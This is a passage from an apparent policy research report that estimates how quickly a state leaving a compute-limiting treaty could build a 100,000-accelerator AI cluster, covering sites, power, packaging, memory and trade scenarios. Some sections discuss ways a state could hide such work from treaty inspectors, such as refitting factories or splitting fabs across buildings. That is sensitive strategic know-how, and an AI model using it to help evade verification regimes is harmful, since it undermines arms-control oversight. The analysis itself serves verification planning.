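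Fortune (2025) reported in January 2025 that xAI was still running temporary generators while the city's utility arranged a new substation at xAI's expense. The substation began delivering 150 megawatts on May 1, 2025 (Greater Memphis Chamber, *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months*, 2025). The cluster had reached 100,000 accelerators eight months before this main grid supply arrived. The substation was running about a year after the conversion began, though the average lead time for transformers alone is 29 months. Either someone found transformers quickly or the utility already had them.

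The fast build led to a temporary drop in capacity later. Epoch AI estimates that the site's usable IT power fell from 340 to 268 megawatts in September 2025, while it was removing air-cooled chillers and adding cooling towers, and recovered in November.

#### Colossus 2

SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a filing for its stock market listing, says the first cluster took 122 days to bring online at Colossus 1 and 91 days at Colossus 2. The Colossus 1 figure fits Epoch AI's record, but at Colossus 2, 233 days passed between the first land clearing and the image that Epoch AI matches to the first cluster. SpaceX's count must start later, perhaps when workers began fitting out the building. For a state that also has to prepare the land and power, Epoch AI's figure of about eight months is the better guide.

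That first cluster had about 110,000 accelerators. The site had added another 330,000 by June 2026, or about 41,000 a month. It reached nearly a gigawatt of IT power 16 months after the land clearing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years for large American sites to go from the start of construction to a gigawatt.

The local grid supplied little of the power for the first cluster. The Memphis utility wrote in May 2025 that it had not received a final request for grid power at the site (MLGW, 2025). Scientific American reports that the company brought in portable turbines because the grid couldn't deliver enough electricity in time.

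#### Abilene

The developer Crusoe began clearing land in Abilene a month after xAI started on the Electrolux factory. The site already had a substation, built in 2022 and expanded in 2024. Epoch AI considers it large enough for the first two buildings, though their combined peak would be higher than 200 megawatts. Five gas turbines were in place by the time the first building opened. The first racks arrived in June 2025, and the first building was fully running in September, 16 months after clearing began.

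Abilene had a substation but no building, and it took four times as long to start as Colossus 1, which had a building but very little grid power. This suggests that an existing building can save more time than an existing grid connection, but two cases aren't enough to establish that, and the companies had different plans.

#### Horinger

Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia is the slowest of the four. Its first AI building started running 20 months after land clearing, with only 42 megawatts of IT power. Each later building has taken about two years from the start of shell construction to full operation. Rystad Energy's *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030* reports that Chinese operators mainly rely on grid power, so Huawei probably didn't need temporary turbines.

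A company that expects its accelerators to arrive slowly has little reason to pay for a rushed building, so this schedule doesn't show how fast Chinese builders can work.

### How the fast builders avoided the queue

Existing buildings saved the most time. SpaceX reports 122 days for a factory that already had a roof, and compares this with an industry benchmark of about two years for a new 100-megawatt data center on open land. The 122 days is close to Epoch AI's assumption that a data center normally starts running 150 days after its roof is complete, which allows for the interior, the racks and the network.

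Mobile turbines replaced the grid connection. They come on trailers and need no new power station, but turbines supplying 300 megawatts at 35 percent efficiency burn about two million cubic meters of gas a day, so the site has to be near a large pipeline. In May 2025, MLGW was still studying whether it could provide the extra gas capacity that xAI had requested for Colossus 2.

The turbines also need permits. SemiAnalysis reports that in mid-2025 xAI bought a former Duke Energy power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line from Memphis. Mississippi let it run turbines there for up to 12 months without a permit, and new power lines carried the electricity to Colossus 2. In March 2026, regulators approved a permanent plant with 41 turbines. A government leaving the treaty could simply suspend its air-quality rules.

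xAI installed 150 megawatts of batteries at Colossus 1 to carry the site through outages and hours of high demand on the grid. The batteries also help with the large swings in load particular to training, which occur because thousands of chips start and stop work at the same moment. Zhou lists these swings among the things that make AI data centers hard for a grid to serve. Small turbines without batteries would have trouble following the swings.

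A government could also connect a site before reinforcing the grid, on condition that the site shuts down when demand peaks. Texas does something similar with new power plants, which can connect early if they agree to cut their output when lines are full. Grids have a lot of spare capacity outside peak hours. In 2024, 42 percent of capacity on the main Texas grid went unused for half the time. A training run could pause for a few hours on the hottest days and lose little.

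Some of these methods depend on foreign suppliers. A state under embargo might not be able to rent turbines, and its own industry might not make them. It could collect diesel generators instead. A data center's backup generators can often power the whole site at peak and would already be connected, though running them for months would be noisy, dirty and expensive.

### Starting before the chips arrive

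The strongest objection to treating power as the bottleneck is that a withdrawing state can prepare the site before its accelerators arrive. American AI companies run short of power partly because they can buy chips by the hundred thousand. But on the earlier estimates, a state that orders packaging machines at clock zero would not have its first 100,000 accelerators until some time between months 14 and 23, even with enough memory. To have the site ready by month 14, a state that followed Abilene's schedule would have to start building five months before clock zero. If it could refit a factory in four months, it could wait until month 10.

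The state has less time to prepare power and a building if it has stored parts. With a complete stockpile, it could finish its first cluster's accelerators before clock zero, in which case it would need a site that was ready or nearly ready when it withdrew. Accelerators seized from monitored data centers would usually come with a powered building, unless other governments had destroyed it.

#### Refitting a data center

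An ordinary data center has power, cooling, backup generators and fiber, but one NVL72 rack needs as much power as six to ten ordinary racks. It also needs liquid cooling, which the building may lack. The state could instead use air-cooled servers with eight H100-class accelerators each. Based on Epoch AI's figure for Colossus 1, such a server uses about 11 kilowatts, including its share of the network, so one would fit within the 12 to 20 kilowatts of an ordinary rack.

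A first cluster would then fill 12,500 racks. The cables would be longer and more of the links would have to be optical, but the state could leave the power and cooling mostly as they were. Finding that many racks in one place would be harder. Few ordinary data centers are that large, and the state would have to move the racks' existing workloads elsewhere.

China may have more spare data center space than most countries. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough* describes how competition among local governments and speculative building left many data centers idle. It also calls the resulting infrastructure fragmented, so the idle space may not provide one good site for a training cluster.

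#### Refitting a factory

A factory can already have a large power connection even if it has no server racks. In Lordstown, Ohio, OpenAI plans to use a former Foxconn plant that already has a substation, and Epoch AI expects the data center there to reach no more than 0.3 gigawatts. At 0.3 gigawatts, it would have just enough power for 100,000 Blackwell accelerators. The cooling equipment would be new, but crews can install chillers outside the building while electricians work inside.

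A government, unlike a company, can shut a working factory and take its electricity. Large aluminum smelters draw hundreds of megawatts around the clock. Works in Progress describes cutting existing demand as the fastest way to make room for large new users. To power one cluster, a state would need to close one smelter or a group of plants with the same demand, and it would lose their output for as long as the cluster ran.

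#### What other governments would see

An early start gives the other parties more warning. AI data centers stand out in satellite images because of their cooling equipment, generators and substations. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) distinguishes the AI buildings at Horinger from nearly identical ones nearby by the number of cooling towers on their roofs.

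A refit would be harder to spot. One low-power server per rack needs no more cooling than the building already has, and a big substation at a factory has an innocent explanation. Epoch AI also admits its method misses some designs, such as standard Amazon buildings with no obvious fans outside. Inspectors would need to list large powered buildings in advance, including factories, as well as watch for new construction.

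### Chips waiting for power, or power for chips

Evidence from the United States mostly points to power as the constraint. According to the NYU institute, nearly half of the 12 gigawatts of data center capacity planned for 2026 faces delay or cancellation, and the utility AEP Ohio has paused new data center connections. Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories* describes how xAI brought its chips into use in stages because the power supply lagged behind their demand. This evidence doesn't show how many accelerators sit idle, because owners of delayed data centers often order chips later or send them to another site.

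Horinger is one of the largest AI data centers in China. Cottier and Bye estimate that it had about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs in operation by November 2026. Together, these chips have the computing power of 81,000 H100s (90 percent range: 36,000 to 141,000), or about 7 percent of the computing power at Colossus 2.

The gap has two parts. Colossus 2 has 5.6 times as much IT power in use, and it gets 2.5 times as much computing from each megawatt:

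**(946 / 170) × (1,112,000 / 946) / (81,000 / 170) ≈ 14**

A state that makes up for a shortage of accelerators with less efficient chips therefore needs more power. To match 100,000 Blackwell accelerators with 910Cs, it would need about 640 to 740 megawatts at the site instead of 250 to 300. That is manageable in Inner Mongolia but would be hard in a country with little spare grid capacity.

The Horinger estimate can't prove that chips were the limit there, because Cottier and Bye didn't count chips directly. They estimated the buildings' power, then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips would fill them, assuming a four-month lag from sale to use. They also assumed that 76 percent of the racks were full, the rate reported for the wider development zone. Some empty racks are normal in any large data center.

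Other evidence strengthens the case for a chip shortage. DeepSeek is building a site of about one gigawatt in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, which could open in part in late 2027 or early 2028 (The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*). It plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, and TechNode (2026) reports that the schedule depends on how many Huawei can make. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei for 2026. Bernstein analysts cited by the Daily Star say China has lagged the United States in building data centers and bringing computing power online, despite its cheap electricity.

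A withdrawing state would at first be more like Huawei than xAI, because it would have electricity before it had many accelerators. Electricity could become scarce during a sustained buildup. The large packaging line described earlier would finish 112,000 accelerators a month, which would need another 330 megawatts every month at Abilene's power use per accelerator. The 2.4 million accelerators made by month 24 would need about 7 gigawatts, or 8 percent of the record demand on the main Texas grid. The state would have to add accelerators almost three times as fast as Colossus 2 did. One closed smelter would no longer provide enough power, and the state would have to wait for hundreds of transformers and turbines instead of a few.

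## Three withdrawing states on one calendar

How long a state would wait for its first cluster depends partly on where its suppliers are. The United States, China and Taiwan all make advanced phone chips, but none of them has every later step at home. The calendar below combines measurements, estimates and guesses, so its dates are a scenario and not a forecast. Taiwan belongs to few treaties because most governments don't recognize it as a state, but its factories are too important to leave out.

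### What each state has at home

| Step | United States | China | Taiwan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logic dies | Yes | Yes, with lower yields | Yes |
| HBM | No | Small volumes | Yes, from Micron |
| Advanced packaging | Intel only | Yes | Yes, nearly all CoWoS |
| Substrates | Mostly imports | Yes, with imported film | Yes, with imported film and glass |
| Servers | Yes, with imported parts | Yes | Yes |
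| Network parts | Lasers; imports most switch chips | Transceivers; imports the fastest lasers | Switch chips; imports lasers |
| Power equipment | Some, with long waits | Yes | Some; imports turbines and fuel |

The first three rows are based on reports about particular factories in 2026. The rows for servers, network parts and power equipment are assumptions based on general trade patterns, as is the entry for Chinese substrates.

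#### The United States

TSMC's Arizona plant supplies Apple with 100 million chips a year, according to AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026). At about 450 phone chips per wafer, that takes roughly 18,500 wafers a month. The plant already makes Blackwell wafers too, so it is close to a real example of a fab a government could repurpose. The capacity it uses for phone chips could produce the logic wafers for 100,000 B200s in about 11 days.

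TSMC's American fabs send all their chips to Taiwan for packaging, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout chips built in America*. If the Arizona plant switched all its phone capacity to accelerators, it would need about 24,000 packaging wafers a month, and TSMC has no capacity for them in the United States in 2026.

The packaging contractor Amkor is building a plant nearby, which I-Connect007 expects to open in 2027 or 2028. When Amkor and TSMC first agreed to work together in October 2024, TSMC listed CoWoS among the methods they might use there. In September 2026, Amkor announced that customers had already committed to more clean room space than the 33,000 square meters in the first phase. A second phase would add 60,000 square meters by the end of 2029. TSMC also plans two packaging plants in Arizona, but in January 2026 it was still applying for a permit for the first,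 according to Focus Taiwan.

US wafer production is growing sooner than US packaging. TSMC's second Arizona fab was due to receive machines in the last quarter of 2026, and the third in September 2027 (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*). The United States may therefore depend more on Taiwanese packaging for a few years before that dependence falls.

Intel's operation in New Mexico is the only large advanced packaging operation in the United States, and it mainly packages Intel's own stacked chips. Nobody makes HBM in the country. Micron, an American company, makes its HBM in Taiwan and Japan, while its plant in Virginia makes ordinary DRAM.

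#### China

China has the opposite problem, with plenty of packaging and little HBM. Foreign chip companies have sent assembly work to JCET, Tongfu and Huatian for decades. The memory maker YMTC already joins wafers copper to copper, which is harder than the soldering in CoWoS. According to Epoch AI, export controls don't cover wafer bonders or the machines that cut thinned wafers, but do cover the tools that fill vias with copper.

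Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 accelerators in 2025, or about 67,000 a month. If Chinese firms packaged them all, they could package enough for a first cluster in six weeks. Memory is much scarcer than packaging capacity. CXMT is only starting limited production of HBM3E, and Epoch AI assumes that the next Chinese supplier, XMC, makes a tenth as much as CXMT.

#### Taiwan

Taiwan comes closest to having the whole chain. Phones still brought in 22 percent of TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026), so the company has plenty of phone-chip capacity to switch to AI chips. It was already converting 5-nanometer machines to 3-nanometer production and moving work between processes.

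TSMC's packaging is in short supply, but a first cluster needs only 8,900 packaging wafers, about two days of TSMC's estimated capacity at the end of 2026. Taiwan's weak points are the film and glass cloth it buys from Japan, and the fuel it imports for nearly all its power stations.

### The inputs

The scenario varies three conditions:

- **Downstream lines.** If they are running, the world's HBM and packaging lines are as large as in late 2026. If they are idle, a worldwide ban has removed the special machines, and nobody has HBM to sell.
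- **Trade.** If it is open, other countries sell the state what they sell it in late 2026, so China still can't legally import HBM. If it is cut, the state gets no chips, materials, machines or repairs, but can still buy food and fuel.
- **Stock.** The state has either no special stock or a complete set of parts for one cluster, including network parts.

The United States and Taiwan make the B200. China makes the Ascend 950DT, which needs only four HBM stacks. At CXMT's poor yields, 100,000 of them would take about 34,000 DRAM wafers, slightly more than the 31,000 that experienced manufacturers would need for 100,000 B200s. Every state has a proven design and starts preparing its site at clock zero. The date of the cluster is

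**the later of (last accelerator + racks) and (site ready), plus start-up**

| Input | Fast | Middle | Slow | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finished wafer to accelerator, months | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | Estimate from industry figures |
| New packaging line, order to 100,000th B200, months | 13 | 14 | 18 | Reported lead times, assumed ramp |
| New HBM line, order to first accelerator, months | 13 | 17 | 21 | Estimate from factory conversions |
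| DRAM wafers a month for HBM | 30,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | Assumption |
| New substrate factory, months | 14 | 20 | 26 | One company's plan |
| Site, months | 4 | 8 | 19 | Observed at three American sites |
| Last accelerator to last rack, months | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | Assumption |
| Start-up, familiar hardware, months | 1 | 1 | 3 | Estimate |
| Start-up, after a ban or on Ascend chips, months | 1 | 3 | 8 | Estimate, partly from DeepSeek's failure |
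| Extra wait for each new line if trade is cut, months | 0 | 6 | 12 | Assumption |

A new HBM line takes four months longer in China, because CXMT has struggled more than the established manufacturers. China's smaller packages shorten the wait for a new packaging line by about a month and a half. The table's limit on DRAM wafers doesn't apply to imported HBM, so with open trade the United States and Taiwan can use 10,000 packaging wafers a month and buy enough memory to fill them.

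The site times are the only inputs that come mainly from observation, and they are American. Evidence on China is mixed. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) says China could switch the power supply of aluminum plants to data centers in less than six months, but this is a judgment about what China could do. Huawei, which was short of chips, took 34 months to reach 100,000 accelerators at its Horinger campus. The eight months used here is a compromise between the two figures.

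### Month by month after a long ban

This is the calendar for the United States or Taiwan with idle lines, open trade, no stock and middle values:

| Month | Chips | Site |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | First AI wafers leave the fab; the state orders packaging, HBM and test equipment | Work begins |
| 6 | Probe cards arrive; testing of stored wafers begins | |
| 8 | Packaging machines arrive | Power and cooling ready |
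| 10 | Packaging line could deliver, but has no memory | Site waits |
| 17 | First complete accelerators | |
| 20 | 100,000th accelerator | |
| 21 | | Last racks installed |
| 24 | | Cluster works |

The site is ready 13 months before the last racks arrive, so the state could start building it in month 13 without losing any time. Packaging has only six months of slack. With enough memory, it could have delivered 100,000 accelerators by month 14 instead of month 20.

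Recent evidence from Taiwan suggests that those six months could disappear. Qin and Yang's *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* reports that TSMC was installing machines at its Chiayi packaging site by December 2025 and that the first plant there was in mass production by July 2026. That suggests a gap of perhaps half a year between installation and mass production, whereas the scenario starts production on the day the machines arrive. With a six-month gap, packaging and memory would finish together.

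### When the first cluster would work

The next table gives the month in which 100,000 accelerators first work together. The ranges in parentheses run from the result with every input at its fast value to the result with every input at its slow value. Both extremes are unlikely, so the true uncertainty for any one case is probably narrower, provided the inputs are about right.

| Lines | Trade | Stock | United States | China | Taiwan |
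| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running | Open | None | 9 (5–22) | 11 (5–27) | 9 (5–22) |
| Running | Open | One cluster | 9 | 11 | 9 |
| Running | Cut | None | 30 (18–45) | 11 (5–27) | 9 (5–22) |
| Running | Cut | One cluster | 9 | 11 | 9 |
| Idle | Open | None | 24 (16–37) | 28 (20–42) | 24 (16–37) |
| Idle | Open | One cluster | 18 | 17 | 18 |
| Idle | Cut | None | 32 (18–50) | 34 (20–54) | 30 (16–49) |
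| Idle | Cut | One cluster | 24 | 23 | 24 |

If production lines are already running and trade is open, the completion date in all three states depends on when the site is ready. The accelerators for an American or Taiwanese cluster would be ready in the fourth month, well before the building. Stockpiling parts therefore saves no time unless the state also prepares the site early.

Cutting trade hurts the United States far more than the others when lines are running, because most of the lines it depends on are abroad. It would have to convert a DRAM fab and build a substrate factory, and the substrates would arrive last. Stockpiling substrates would be cheap, but it would bring the date forward by only two months, because HBM would then be the limit.

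Having a complete set of parts would save the United States 21 months if Intel could package them. The scenario assumes that Intel can handle the equivalent of 3,000 packaging wafers a month and has adapted the accelerator's package to its own process before withdrawal. Intel publishes no such capacity figure and no plan to adapt the package. If Intel couldn't do the work, the United States would have to equip a new line, and the date would move from month 9 to month 22.

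Cutting off trade barely delays China's first cluster, since China already has to do without legal HBM imports. It doesn't delay Taiwan's either, but only if Micron's Taiwanese plants keep running and can devote 10,000 wafers a month to HBM. Micron doesn't publish that capacity, and its American managers might refuse to help.

A long ban removes most of the differences between the states. All three must order similar machines and wait for similar memory lines, and their dates fall within four months of each other whether trade is open or cut. If they have a stock of parts, packaging becomes the limit in all three.

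### How long fabs would last without repairs

The dates for cut trade assume that existing fabs keep working, which may be too generous. Patel and colleagues expected that if the United States blocked all equipment and service with any American content, existing Chinese fabs would be severely handicapped, if not inoperable, within six months. In *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), CNAS, a Washington think tank, expects China's lithography machines to degrade significantly within a year if ASML, their Dutch maker, stops maintaining them. It cites one expert who says the machines need this service about every six months.

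The two estimates differ partly because the first covers almost all chipmaking tools and the second covers only lithography. Both works argue for tighter controls, so they may stress how well a cutoff would work. No government has yet tried a cutoff this broad against a large chip industry. CNAS also reports that Chinese firms bought $38 billion of equipment from the five leading foreign suppliers in 2024. Those firms may also have stored spare parts.

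Even under the six-month estimate, China would have time for a first cluster if its HBM lines were running. At 10,000 wafers a month, it could make enough memory for about 176,000 accelerators before production stopped. Logic dies would be even less of a problem, because the Arizona plant's phone-chip capacity could produce enough for 1.6 million B200s in six months, and stockpiled dies could be used without a working fab.

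If the same estimate held after a ban, the damage would be much greater. The DRAM fab might fail more than a year before its new HBM equipment was ready, so the state would have to make DRAM wafers in the first months and store them unfinished. If it couldn't, it would never reach the milestones dated for the case with idle lines, cut trade and no stock. Taiwanese and American fabs also depend on ASML, but the United States could keep more of its other machines running because Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are based there. It could also retaliate by withholding service from fabs elsewhere.

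Chipmakers can get around cutoffs, however. Patel and colleagues describe two SMIC fabs joined by an overhead track that carries wafers between them. One was on the US blacklist, while the other could import tools for older kinds of chips. Treaty inspectors could miss a similar arrangement if they classified each building separately.

### Equal chip counts, unequal clusters

China's cluster is working in month 11, two months after the American and Taiwanese ones, but it has only about a fifth of the computing power of either. Its 100,000 Ascend 950DTs equal 50,000 H100s, while the 100,000 B200s in each of the other clusters equal about 250,000.

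To match the other two, China would need 500,000 accelerators and 170,000 DRAM wafers. At 10,000 wafers a month, the cluster would be ready around month 23 instead of month 11. If CXMT had reached the 30,000 wafers a month that SemiAnalysis forecast for the end of 2026, packaging would become the limit and the cluster would be ready around month 14, assuming China could prepare enough sites. CXMT's slow start makes month 23 more plausible for a state withdrawing now.

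The gap is similar in the second year. The table gives each state's monthly output of finished accelerators by month 24, without stocks and at middle values, with H100-equivalents in parentheses.

| Lines | Trade | United States | China | Taiwan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running | Open | 112,000 (280,000) | 29,000 (15,000) | 112,000 (280,000) |
| Running | Cut | 0 | Up to 29,000 (15,000) | Up to 32,000 (80,000) |
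| Idle | Open | 32,000 (80,000) | 29,000 (15,000) | 32,000 (80,000) |
| Idle | Cut | 0 | 0 | Up to 32,000 (80,000) |

The entries marked "up to" apply only if fabs can keep running without foreign service. The top row depends on an assumed capacity of 10,000 packaging wafers a month, and Taiwan could package over ten times that many if it can get the memory.

These numbers are small compared with commercial production. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, or 1.9 million a month. But even 112,000 B200s a month would need about 4 gigawatts of new power a year, which is a lot for Taiwan, where peak demand is around 40 gigawatts.

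China's figures leave out accelerators without HBM. If Huawei kept making 750,000 Ascend 950PRs a year, it would add about 62,000 accelerators a month, or 31,000 H100-equivalents. That would triple the computing power in the table to 46,000 H100-equivalents a month, close to the 41,000 implied by Epoch AI's 2026 estimates for the two Ascend 950 versions with Chinese memory. The two figures share some inputs, so the match is only a check on the arithmetic.

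### Changing one input at a time

The next table starts from two cases for the United States or Taiwan, both with open trade and no stock. Each row changes one input and gives the new date and the step that limits it.

| Change | Lines running | Lines idle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9, site | 24, memory |
| Site ready at clock zero | 5, packaging and test | 24, memory |
| Site takes 19 months | 20, site | 24, memory |
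| 12 percent of logic dies work, not 60 | 9, site | 24, memory |
| Packaging peaks at 1,000 wafers a month | 13, packaging | 30, memory and then packaging |
| HBM for one cluster in stock | 9, site | 18, packaging |
| New HBM line processes 5,000 wafers a month | 9, site | 27, memory |
| Start-up takes eight months | 16, site | 29, memory |
| Graphics memory and ordinary packages | 9, site | 13, testing |

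Even a logic yield too low for a viable commercial product changes neither date. The site matters a great deal, but only when lines are running. In that case, packaging becomes a bigger constraint than the site only if the state has capacity for fewer than about 2,000 packaging wafers a month. A treaty that capped accelerator production at a low level could leave the state with that little capacity.

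Some changes help only in combination. After a ban, a stock of HBM saves six months, and then packaging becomes the bottleneck. If the state had also ordered its packaging machines eight months early and had its test equipment ready, the bottleneck would be the site, and the cluster would start working in month 11.

The last row describes a cluster of cards like Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, which doesn't need CoWoS. After a ban, the state could have 100,000 of them working almost a year before its first HBM cluster, as long as the ban hadn't restricted graphics memory production. They would equal about 50,000 H100s, a fifth of the B200 cluster.

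If China's production lines are already running, memory becomes the bottleneck instead of the site when CXMT processes fewer than about 6,800 HBM wafers a month. At CXMT's estimated rate for the end of 2025, 5,000 wafers a month, the first cluster would slip from month 11 to month 13. China could avoid that delay by using the 950PR, which needs no HBM.

Whether a ban on accelerators would stop Intel's US packaging lines matters more than any row in the table. The lines mainly package Intel's own chips, so they might keep running. If they did, a US government with a full set of stored parts could have its cluster in month 11 instead of month 24, even after a long ban with trade cut off. Inspectors would have to decide whether a packaging line for PC processors counts as a line for AI chips.
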